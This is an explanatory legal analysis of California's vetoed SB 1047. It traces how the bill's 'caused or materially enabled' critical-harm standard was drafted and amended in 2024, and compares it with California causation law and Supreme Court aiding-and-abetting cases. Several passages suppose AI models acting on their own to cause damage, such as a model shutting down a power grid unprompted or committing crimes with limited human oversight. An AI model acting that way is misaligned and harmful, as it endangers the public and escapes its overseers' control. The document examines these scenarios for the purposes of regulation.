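# The "cause or materially enable" harm standard in California's SB 1047

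## What was SB 1047, and what did its harm standard do?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill aimed to prevent disasters such as an attack with a biological weapon or the sabotage of critical infrastructure. It counted a disaster as a "critical harm" only if an AI model had "caused or materially enabled" it, and the developer's main duties all depended on that definition.

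### From introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Its sponsors, which in Sacramento means advocacy groups that promote a bill from outside the legislature, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California. His office's launch announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described a set of basic precautions for a handful of very large companies. According to the announcement, models above the bill's threshold would be substantially more powerful than any system then in existence, so the bill at first covered no existing model.

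SB 1047 drew no votes against it in three Senate committees and passed the Senate 32–1 on May 21, according to BillSponsor's log, *California Senate Bill 1047*. Bustamante's (2024) *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* recounts that opposition grew over the summer, even though Senator Scott Wiener made substantial changes on August 15 in response to industry advice. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. (The Assembly count is from the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The same-day announcement from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives 49–15.) The legislature amended the text ten times before it passed.

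The bill had supporters and opponents both inside and outside the AI industry. Kohler's overview for the Carnegie Endowment, *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, along with the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and two California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support after obtaining some amendments. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in the field, supported it with fewer reservations. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that no amount of clarification could repair the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting among other things that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions.

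### Whom the bill covered

Under the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model counted as a *covered model* only if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have set the compute threshold, while the dollar threshold would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

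Companies also fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on additional data. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

A *covered model derivative* was a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, changed other than by fine-tuning, fine-tuned below the threshold for a new covered model, or combined with other software. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costs $30 million, so a $20 million fine-tune yields a derivative and a $40 million fine-tune yields a new covered model. Oddly, the fine-tuning clause mentions only fine-tunes costing more than $10 million, so on a literal reading a $50,000 fine-tune yields neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

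This looks like a drafting slip, but it matters less than it might seem because the bill required developers to explain in detail how their tests dealt with later modifications to a model. It defined those modifications to include removing safeguards and any fine-tuning, regardless of cost.

A *developer* was the person, usually a company, who trained a covered model or who fine-tuned one above both fine-tuning thresholds. Suppose a company spends $150 million training a covered model, and a hospital then connects a copy to its booking software. The hospital is using a derivative, but it is not a developer and has no duties under the bill. The company's cybersecurity and shutdown duties covered only the derivatives it controlled, but its duty to take safeguards and the ban on risky releases also extended to other people's copies. A company that published its model's weights, the numbers that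 make up a trained model and allow anyone to run or alter it, therefore had to consider what strangers might do with them.

### Reasonable care and the written protocol

The bill never defined *reasonable care*. In negligence law, the term means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and Californians already owed each other something close to it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an early version of the bill, cites section 1714(a) of the Civil Code as existing liability law. That section makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". An earlier draft of SB 1047 used "reasonable assurance" as its standard instead.

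SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging a developer's care: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". A comparison with its rivals would have helped or hurt a developer's case, but it could not have won just by showing that they were equally lax.

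That plan was the *safety and security protocol*, a written document that every developer needed before it began training a covered model. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its testing procedure and when it would shut a model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. Senior staff had to ensure that the company followed the protocol as written. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, review the protocol every year, and give the state's Attorney General the full text on request. The bill largely left developers to decide which tests to run and what score was too dangerous, subject to the standard of reasonable care. From 2026, it required an outside auditor to examine compliance each year.

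### Where "cause or materially enable" appears

SB 1047 defined a critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm. The harm had to arise in one of the ways the bill listed, and a covered model or its derivative had to have caused or materially enabled it. The phrase "cause or materially enable", or a close variant, recurs throughout the operative provisions.

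| Provision | What it required | Test that used the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, before training | Set out protections and tests in writing | Protections must meet the duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm |
| Other measures, before training | Take reasonable care to implement them | Whether models pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms |
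| Assessment, before release | Assess the model; keep the tests and results | Whether the model is "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm |
| Safeguards, before release | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate ones | Preventing the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm |
| Ban on release | Do not release the model | Whether there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm |
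| Yearly statement to the Attorney General | Describe the possible harms and the chance that the protocol will fail | Harms that the model may reasonably cause or materially enable |
| Incident reports | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Includes unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Do not silence or punish employees who go to state officials | Reasonable cause to believe that a model poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm |
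| State regulations and guidance | The Government Operations Agency updates compute thresholds and advises developers | Risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms |

The table uses "release" as shorthand. The assessment, the safeguards and the ban also applied when a developer used a model internally for any purpose beyond training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. For example, they applied to a company that kept a powerful model to itself and used it to write software.

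The assessment covered whether a model could materially enable a critical harm, while the ban depended on the risk that it would actually do so. For example, testers might find that a model can give substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, and the developer might then train it to refuse such requests, screen its users and monitor their queries. The model would still be capable of materially enabling a critical harm, and the developer would have to record that result, but it could release the model if the remaining risk was not unreasonable.

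Developers also had to report incidents even if no critical harm had occurred. A reportable incident was one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. Theft of a model's weights could qualify, as could a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. Only the provision on unauthorized use repeated the phrase "cause or materially enable", while the others relied on it through the definition of critical harm.

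The whistleblower provision went further than the rest. It protected an employee who reported a dangerous model even if the employer had broken no law, and even if the model was too small to be a covered model. But the bill defined a critical harm as one that a *covered* model or its derivative had caused or materially enabled, so on a literal reading a smaller model could never pose a risk of critical harm. A court would probably have ignored this inconsistency, because the express mention of smaller models would otherwise be pointless, and the bill told courts to read it liberally.

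The protocol's testing clause has a related inconsistency, since it refers to an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm and omits "materially". The omission probably changes nothing, because the definition of critical harm already included that word, so a developer testing for critical harms was still testing for harms that its model might cause or materially enable. Someone could still cite the omission to argue for a broader duty.

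### Defining a harm is not the same as imposing liability

News reports often simplified the bill's liability rules. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025), for example, described SB 1047 as legislation that would have "held large companies liable for harm caused by their technology". This is partly right, because the Attorney General could have sued a developer for damages and, in some cases, civil penalties. But the suit had to be for a violation of the bill, and a critical harm was not in itself a violation. The words "caused or materially enabled" determined which harms counted, while whether the developer had done anything wrong depended mostly on reasonable care and unreasonable risk.

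Suppose, for example, that a developer tests its model thoroughly, adopts safeguards as good as any in the industry and releases it. An attacker then gets around the safeguards in a way no careful person would have foreseen, and does $600 million of damage to a power grid, which would have been impossible without the model. This would very likely have been a critical harm, but the developer would not have breached its duty to take reasonable care over safeguards. A developer that skipped the assessment and released its model would have broken the law even if nothing bad happened, though the Attorney General's remedies would have been narrower without an injury or an imminent threat.

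The ban on release fits this account less well than the other duties do. It prohibited release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it did not mention the developer's care or knowledge. Read strictly, it could apply to a conscientious developer whose model had a danger that nobody could have detected at the time. A milder reading seems more likely, because "unreasonable risk" is the language of negligence, where courts ordinarily judge a risk by what a careful person could have known beforehand, but the text does not settle the point. Even on the strict reading, a violation would have depended on how risky the release was, and a later disaster would only have been evidence of that risk.

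The bill's backers described it the same way. At its introduction, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the Attorney General could act against a developer that caused severe harm "by behaving irresponsibly", or whose negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which explains the late changes, gives the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer did not cause or materially enable the harm. The developer "would only be held liable if" its model had materially enabled the criminal. The passage makes material enablement necessary for liability but does not make it sufficient. Supporters had an interest in making the bill sound modest, and their summaries would not have bound a court, but the enrolled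 text mostly supports their description on this point.

The bill expressly left existing law in place, so victims of a disaster could still have sued a developer for ordinary negligence, whether or not the Attorney General took action.

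## How did the wording change during 2024?

SB 1047 did not contain the standard "caused or materially enabled" when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. Through the spring, the bill used the term *hazardous capability*, whose definition expressly compared what someone could do with a covered model to what they could do without one. An Assembly committee removed that comparison in June, and amendments in August restored part of it.

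| Version | How the model had to contribute | Comparison with a world without the model | Harms from public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | It could "be used to enable" a listed harm | The harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | No separate exception |
| June 18 committee draft | The harm was "caused or enabled by" it | None | Left out if the information was "otherwise publicly accessible" |
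| Final text, after the August amendments | The harm was "caused or materially enabled by" it | Suggested by "materially", but not spelled out | Left out only if an "ordinary person" could reasonably find the information elsewhere |

### Hazardous capability

The March 20 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, defined a hazardous capability as a model's capacity to enable any of four kinds of harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. The four kinds were close to those in the final bill: mass casualties from weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model's own criminal conduct, and comparably severe threats.

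Suppose a model gives a terrorist group a recipe for a nerve agent. This help would not have shown a hazardous capability if the group could easily have found an equally good recipe in a library, because the model would have made the attack hardly any easier. It probably would have shown one if the group would otherwise have had to recruit a trained chemist, even if the attack would still have been possible without the model.

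The comparison was with a world without any covered models, not just without the model in question. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous covered model. By June 5, the comparison removed only covered models that did not qualify for a "limited duty exemption". That exemption was for models whose developers could give reasonable assurance that they had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The imagined attacker could thus use exempt models, and only help beyond what those models offered would have counted. This was somewhat circular, because a model's exemption depended on its having no hazardous capability, which in turn depended on which models were exempt.

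Unlike the later definition, this one also helped decide which developers had to follow most of the bill's rules. Under the March version, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" before training a model, certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications, and a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A developer that could not make the determination had to write a safety protocol, build a way to shut the model down and test the model after training. The final bill required every developer of a covered model to do these things.

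The early text mostly covered cases in which a model enabled harm and a person caused it by misusing the model. The restriction on release, for example, concerned the risk that a person would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. This focus on misuse fitted poorly with the third kind of harm on the list, in which a model acts by itself without anyone using it to do damage. The March restriction on training mentioned that the model itself might use its hazardous capabilities, but the restriction on release did not.

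The Senate passed the bill in May with the hazardous-capability wording, which was still in the bill when it reached its first Assembly committee.

### Why the Assembly committee removed the comparison

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, proposed dropping the term "hazardous capability", partly to simplify the bill. The bill alternated between that term and "critical harm", which it defined only by reference to the definition of "hazardous capability". The committee's draft defined a critical harm directly, as any listed harm "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". It also removed the limited duty exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before the model existed.

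The committee's other reason was that the comparison could excuse too much. For example, the committee warned that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife.

The robot with a knife is not a very good example if taken literally. The June 5 text required at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct, which such a robot would be unlikely to cause. The attack would probably have fallen outside the bill with or without the comparison, unless a court treated it as a comparably grave threat. The committee's draft made the example somewhat more realistic by adding mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar figure.

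Asking how difficult a harm would have been without a model makes sense if somebody wanted to cause it. When a robot attacks people on its own, there may be no such person, and how easy it is to buy a knife has no bearing on whether the robot's maker should have built a safer one. The same problem could arise at the scale the bill covered. If a model shut down a power grid without being asked to, its developer could have argued that a saboteur with explosives would have managed the same thing. That argument would often have failed, because doing $500 million of damage is difficult by most means, but it is hard to see why the developer should have been able to make it at all.

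This is a reason to drop the comparison only for models that act on their own, so the committee could have kept it for people who use models as tools. Instead, it removed the comparison for every kind of harm, and the new text did not say how much a model had to help before it had "enabled" something. "Enable" ordinarily means "make possible", which might have set a limit, but people also use the word more loosely.

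### The exception for public information

According to the committee, Senator Scott Wiener and the bill's sponsors had intended the comparison to address only information that a model might provide but that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the comparison with an exception only for such information. Under the new text, a critical harm did not include harms caused or enabled by information in a model's output "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible".

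The exception covered much less than the comparison had. It dealt with things a user could have looked up, while the comparison had also dealt with work the user could have done without the model or paid someone else to do. Suppose a model wrote attack software that any competent programmer could have written in a weekend. Under the spring text, the model's developer could have argued that the attack would not have been significantly more difficult without the model. Under the June exception, the developer would have had a weaker argument, because nobody had published that software.

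The committee called its solution "imperfect" for two reasons. One was that advanced AI would in effect get some of the protection that the internet has under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The analysis does not develop this point, but the concern seems to be that a developer would escape responsibility for dangerous output merely because someone else had already posted the same material online.

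The other reason was that information on the internet might have come from an advanced AI. If one company's model produced instructions for making a pathogen and a user posted them on a forum, a second company could have said that its own model only repeated public information. The exception would have grown as models put more dangerous material into circulation. The committee did not try to solve this in June. Its analysis lists a narrower exemption for information among the matters the senator had agreed to keep working on.

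At the hearing, Senator Scott Wiener told the committee that he accepted the amendments in its analysis, according to a CalMatters transcript. The next version of the bill in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), which lists every published draft, is dated June 20.

### What the August amendments added

The bill's sponsors presented "materially enabled" as a clarification. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of those sponsors, bases the change on tort law, which governs lawsuits over injuries. According to the overview, ordinary tort law would not treat a developer as having caused or materially enabled an attack if access to its model had not helped the attacker, and the amendment made clear that the bill was not meant to override this rule.

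The August amendment probably did more than clarify the bill. It plausibly only clarified "caused", a word that courts already know how to interpret. But the June text offered "enabled" as an alternative to "caused", so a court might well have concluded that "enabled" covered weaker contributions. The bill's history would have supported that conclusion. A committee had deleted an express comparison with a world without the model, and a plaintiff could have argued that the Legislature no longer wanted judges to make one. The August amendment made this argument much harder to make.

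It also added an exclusion for harms that were not caused or materially enabled by "the developer's creation, storage, use, or release" of a model. The spring test was based on what an attacker could have done without any covered model, while the new exclusion was based on one developer's contribution. A company might therefore have been able to argue that the attacker could have done the same thing with a rival's model, an argument unavailable under the spring text. The bill did not specify whether that argument would succeed.

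The amendment did not restore the words "significantly more difficult", and supporters could have been clearer about what replaced them. The example in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* depends on whether an attacker could "just as easily" have built a dangerous model from scratch. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which covers the bill after the August changes, explains the standard differently. It predicts that judges will often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, and it phrases this question as whether the attacker could "have just caused the harm anyway".

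These explanations can lead to different answers. Suppose a group could build a biological weapon in five years without a model, but builds one in six months with its help.

- Under the March text, the model has a hazardous capability, because the attack would have been significantly more difficult without it.
- Under the explanation in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the developer is probably still within the bill. The group could not have done the same thing just as easily, and the model clearly helped.
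- Under the but-for question, read literally, the developer may be outside the bill, because the group could have caused the harm anyway. A court might reply that an attack four and a half years later is a different harm, or that the group might have given up or been caught.

The second explanation is closer to the old comparison than the third, but neither appears in the bill, which never defined "materially".

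### Changes in other directions

The June draft removed a limit that had been in the bill since at least March. The August text was narrower than the June text, but some of the August changes made the bill broader. The changes to the harm standard during 2024 were therefore not simply a series of concessions to industry.

The clearest change was to the exception for public information. The June version covered publicly accessible information but did not specify who had to be able to access it. The final text covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivative. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the example of someone using an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to release a bioweapon. Each of the papers might be public, so the June exception could have protected the developer, but under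 the August wording the attack would count as a critical harm. The change also partly addressed the committee's concern about information from other AI systems, since a developer could no longer claim that information was public because another covered model would provide it. It is less clear whether the exception would have applied if a model had written the information and a person had then posted it on an ordinary website.

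Amendments also both narrowed and widened the list of harms. Under the June 5 draft, a model's own conduct counted if it did enough damage and would have violated the Penal Code if a human had done it with the necessary mental state. The committee narrowed this to serious or violent felonies. The final version widened it again to Penal Code crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, but also required the model to have acted with limited human oversight. For cyberattacks, the final version required the model to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it, which the June draft did not.

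The ban on release became stricter in June and then looser. Under the spring text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee worried that this only required them to try, so it substituted an outright prohibition, which applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. In the California Legislature's final text, "will" replaced "can". This change could have mattered as much as "materially" did, because under "can" someone could argue that a dangerous capability alone was enough to prevent release, however good the safeguards.

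The word "materially" had appeared in the bill before it was added to the central definition in August. In the June 5 text, a model's unprompted behavior was a reportable safety incident only if it "materially increases the risk" that a hazardous capability would be used. The committee deleted that condition in June, along with the rest of the hazardous-capability language.

### When "materially" entered the definition

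LegiScan lists three versions between the June 20 text and the votes at the end of August, dated July 3, August 19 and August 22. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the limit to materially enabled harms among the new amendments, so it is much more likely that the limit was added in the August 19 version than in the July 3 one.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the August changes, including the new standard of reasonable care, but it still defines a critical harm as one "caused or enabled" by a model. It describes the assessment before release the same way, yet it uses "materially" when describing the new exclusion and the duty to take safeguards. The writer may have been abbreviating, or the August 19 version may have put "materially" in some provisions and the August 22 version added it to others. Either way, the definition must have contained the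 word by August 22, because that version was the last before the final votes.

Letters about the bill from July 23 and August 2 still addressed the older text. An objection that "enabled" could cover even slight help would have been stronger against that text than against the version the Legislature passed.

### The places that still said "causing or enabling"

The committee's June draft required the protocol to identify specific tests for the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, and a neighboring clause on the developer's general duty used the same phrase. By the final version, the neighboring clause said "causing or materially enabling", but the August amendments had left "causing or enabling" in the testing clause.

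A lawyer could have used this difference in wording to argue for a broader testing duty. Courts often presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words, and the drafters kept "enabling" in the testing clause when they rewrote it in August to require a testing procedure instead of specific tests. The difference would also have made sense, because testers may need to look for every way a model could help an attacker before anyone can decide which kinds of help are material.

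An oversight is still more likely. Before release, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially" enable a critical harm, and the testing would have mattered mainly for that assessment. It would have been strange to require developers to test for one thing and assess another.

The definition of critical harm already contained the word "materially", so its omission from the testing clause could have made a difference only in unusual cases. Suppose one company's model designs a pathogen for an attacker and a second company's model merely translates a paragraph of the instructions into Spanish. The resulting deaths are a critical harm because the first model materially enabled them. Read alone, the testing clause might have required the second company to test for the risk that its model would "enable" that harm in a trivial way. But the definition also excluded harms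 that "the developer's" own creation, storage, use or release of a model had not caused or materially enabled. If a court applied that exclusion to each developer separately, as the wording suggests, the deaths would not count as a critical harm for the second company, and its testing duty would be no broader than the rest of the bill.

The phrase "causing or enabling" also remained in the definition of a safety and security protocol, where it referred to the risks of causing or enabling "the creation of covered model derivatives" rather than critical harms. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights enables others to make modified copies, and its protocol had to manage the resulting risks. Adding "materially" would have changed little for such a company, because nobody could make those copies without the weights.

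## What do "cause" and "materially enable" mean in law?

The California Legislature defined neither "cause" nor "materially enable" in SB 1047. For "cause", a California court could have drawn on a large body of negligence law. "Materially enable" has no settled meaning in that law, and the closest comparisons are cases about helping another person to do wrong. Those cases depend heavily on what the helper knew and wanted. The SB 1047 standard included neither factor, which makes the cases less useful for interpreting it.

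### How California courts decide what caused a harm

The simplest test of causation is whether something was a *but-for cause* of the harm. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have ridden home safely, running the light is a but-for cause of the cyclist's injuries.

California courts usually ask juries instead whether the conduct was a *substantial factor* in causing the harm. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), treats conduct as a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it had contributed to the harm. A "remote or trivial" contribution is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

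That last sentence builds the but-for test into the substantial-factor test, and the council warns in its notes that a judge may err by omitting the sentence. The notes cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver blamed a car defect for broken ankles. General Motors had evidence that the crash would have broken them even without the defect, and the California Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to refuse a jury instruction on that theory. By the same logic, a model that an attacker used every day was not a substantial factor if the attacker would have carried out the same attack without it.

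Once something passes the but-for test, the word "substantial" excludes very little. The California Supreme Court has said that even "a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor". It has also criticized defendants who were plainly a but-for cause of an injury but argued that their contribution was too small to count. If a group had solved all but one of fifty problems in building a weapon, and a model solved the last one, the model's developer could not easily argue that solving one problem out of fifty was too small a contribution to count.

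California makes an exception to the but-for test for *concurrent independent causes*, which are forces operating at the same time, each sufficient to produce the harm alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause, but both can be substantial factors. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds* (2017), a California appeals court applied the same idea to cases with more than two causes, where some combinations would have been enough. This reasoning could apply if an attacker used three companies' AI models when any two would have sufficed. No company could then deny causation on the ground that the other two models would have been enough.

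The law is less clear when the alternative was only a backup. Suppose an attacker uses one company's model but would have switched to a rival's equally good model if necessary. The rival's model was never an operating force, so the exception does not seem to apply, and under a literal but-for test the first company's model is not a cause. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a similar case, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died either way, but most people would still say that the drone harmed them. The paper's definition of causation allows some of the actual facts to be held fixed when asking the but-for question. If we hold fixed that nobody used the rival's model, there is no attack without the first model, so the first model is a cause. A California court might reach the same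 result by describing the harm more specifically, but nothing in SB 1047 required it to.

SB 1047 also differs from ordinary negligence law in what must cause the harm. In negligence, the "conduct" that must be a substantial factor is the defendant's culpable act or omission. Under SB 1047's definition of critical harm, the model had to cause or materially enable the harm, whether or not anyone had been careless. If a developer forgot to install a filter that the attacker would have got around anyway, the model may have caused the harm even though the developer's carelessness did not.

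### When a criminal comes between the model and the harm

Most of the disasters that SB 1047 listed involve a criminal who uses a model. The criminal's conduct is an *intervening act*, a later act by someone else that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

An attacker's guilt alone would not have excused a developer. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant remains responsible even if someone else's conduct also played a substantial part in the harm. An intervening act excuses the defendant only if it is a *superseding* cause, which usually means the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it.

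The defendant has to prove this. For a third party's misconduct in general, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires, among other things, that a reasonable person would consider the misconduct "a highly unusual or an extraordinary response to the situation". The council's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) covers crimes and intentional wrongs, and also puts the burden on the defendant. *§ 14.03 Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")*, from a criminal-law treatise, says that courts overstate slightly when they call foreseeability the "linchpin", because the law also distinguishes acts that respond to what the defendant did from acts that merely coincide with it.

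The defense that a third party's crime was unforeseeable would rarely have helped a developer under SB 1047. The bill required developers to assess whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and a company that had written a safety protocol about such attacks would have struggled to call them unforeseeable. The phrase "materially enabled" also implies that someone else may do the damage, so it would have covered almost nothing if every third-party crime relieved the developer of liability. The defense would have been stronger if an attacker had used a model in a way that no careful tester would have imagined.

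Courts can also cut off liability for reasons of public policy, since the causes of any event stretch back to "the dawn of humanity", in the words of the notes to CACI 430. A judge could have used this power to exclude very distant contributions, but probably not the kind of misuse the bill was written to prevent.

### Helping someone else to do wrong

"Materially enable" resembles phrases from areas of law that hold one party responsible for another's wrong. Three recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions have narrowed this kind of liability.

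In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a victim of an ISIS attack on a nightclub in Turkey sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They sued under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", arguing that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarizes the unanimous decision as defining aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. The companies did not meet that standard by treating ISIS like any other user.

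The decision does not define how much assistance is "substantial". In a memo on the case, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts must weigh "knowing" and "substantial" together, so a weaker showing on one requires a stronger showing on the other. Modest help might therefore be enough if the person giving it knows exactly what it is for.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the Mexican government's suit against seven American gun manufacturers. Mexico's basic complaint was that they had failed to take "reasonable care," the same standard SB 1047 used, to keep guns away from traffickers. But a federal statute protects gun companies from most such suits, so Mexico had to argue that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers. The Court unanimously rejected this argument, though it had little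 doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. Aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act and an intent to help the crime succeed, and an ordinary merchant does not become liable just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

The Court contrasted the manufacturers with the pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed, and he was distributing it illegally. It offered special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even after federal officials had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. An AI company would resemble this pharmacy if it pursued a customer it knew was building a weapon, but not if it sold the same subscription to everyone.

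*Smith & Wesson* also repeats the rule that a failure to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had an independent duty to act. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), objects that the Court used this rule to expand the gun industry's already extensive protections. The rule would have protected AI developers much less under SB 1047, because the bill would have created a duty to act.

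The most recent decision concerns *contributory infringement*, which is liability for helping someone else violate a copyright. Before 2026, lower courts imposed it on anyone who knew of an infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). This formula is the closest of these to "caused or materially enabled", and courts did not require much for a contribution to be material. Cox, an internet provider, received 163,148 notices of infringement by its subscribers in about two years. The music companies that sued Cox said it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time. A federal appeals court held that Cox could be liable just for continuing to supply internet access to people it knew were infringing.

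The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A provider is now liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority "seemingly" rejected the older standard of knowledge plus material contribution altogether. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as another basis for liability. She noted in her concurrence that the law sometimes infers intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it, may count as intending to help even without wanting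 anyone to be shot.

A developer could violate SB 1047 without knowing of an attack or wanting it to happen. Suppose a terrorist used a covered model to plan an attack without the developer's knowledge. Under the three Supreme Court decisions, the developer would not be liable for helping, but it could still have violated SB 1047 by skipping tests that a careful company would have run.

The drafters probably left out knowledge and intent on purpose. They set penalties for auditors who broke certain rules "intentionally or with reckless disregard" and mentioned "aiding and abetting" when describing crimes a model might commit on its own, but they used neither phrase for the developer's safety duties. A developer could still have cited the Supreme Court's decisions for the general idea that the seller of a useful tool is not responsible for every customer who uses it to commit a crime. A court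 would probably have replied that SB 1047 made developers responsible for their own carelessness, not for someone else's crime.

The copyright cases are also a poor guide to the word "materially". Courts in those cases could treat merely keeping a customer online as a material contribution because they relied on the knowledge requirement to limit liability. If a court had applied this loose sense of "material" to SB 1047 without also requiring knowledge, the word would have excluded almost nothing.

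### Three readings of "materially enable"

That leaves at least three plausible meanings.

- *Necessity*: the harm would not have happened without the model.
- *Contribution*: the model was more than a trivial contributor, whether or not the harm would have happened anyway. This is roughly CACI 430 without its optional last sentence.
- *Substantial help*: the model made the harm substantially easier or likelier.

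Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p0 without the model and p1 with it. The *baseline* is what the attacker could do without the model, and the *uplift* is the increase in the chance of success, p1 − p0. If every attack that would have succeeded without the model also succeeds with it, the chance that a given successful attack depended on the model is (p1 − p0)/p1.

An example with 100 similar attackers shows why. If each has a 2% chance of success without the model (p0) and a 3% chance with it (p1), then on average two would succeed without the model. With it, the same two succeed and so does one more, so one success in three depended on the model. If the model instead raises the chance from 2% to 20%, 18 of the 20 successes, or nine tenths, depended on it. The fraction is more than one half only if p1 is more than double p0.

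(If the model sometimes hinders attacks, for example by giving bad advice, the fraction could be higher. Some attackers who would have succeeded alone would now fail, so more of the successes would have to come from attackers who needed the model.)

The table adds a skilled group that already has a 40% chance of success. It assumes that the attacker used the model's help and that the usual burden of proof in a California negligence case applies, so the help must more likely than not have been necessary for the attack to succeed.

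| Chance of success without and with the model | Chance that a success depended on the model | Necessity | Contribution | Substantial help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 1/3 | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| 2% and 20% | 9/10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40% and 70% | 3/7 | No | Yes | Yes |
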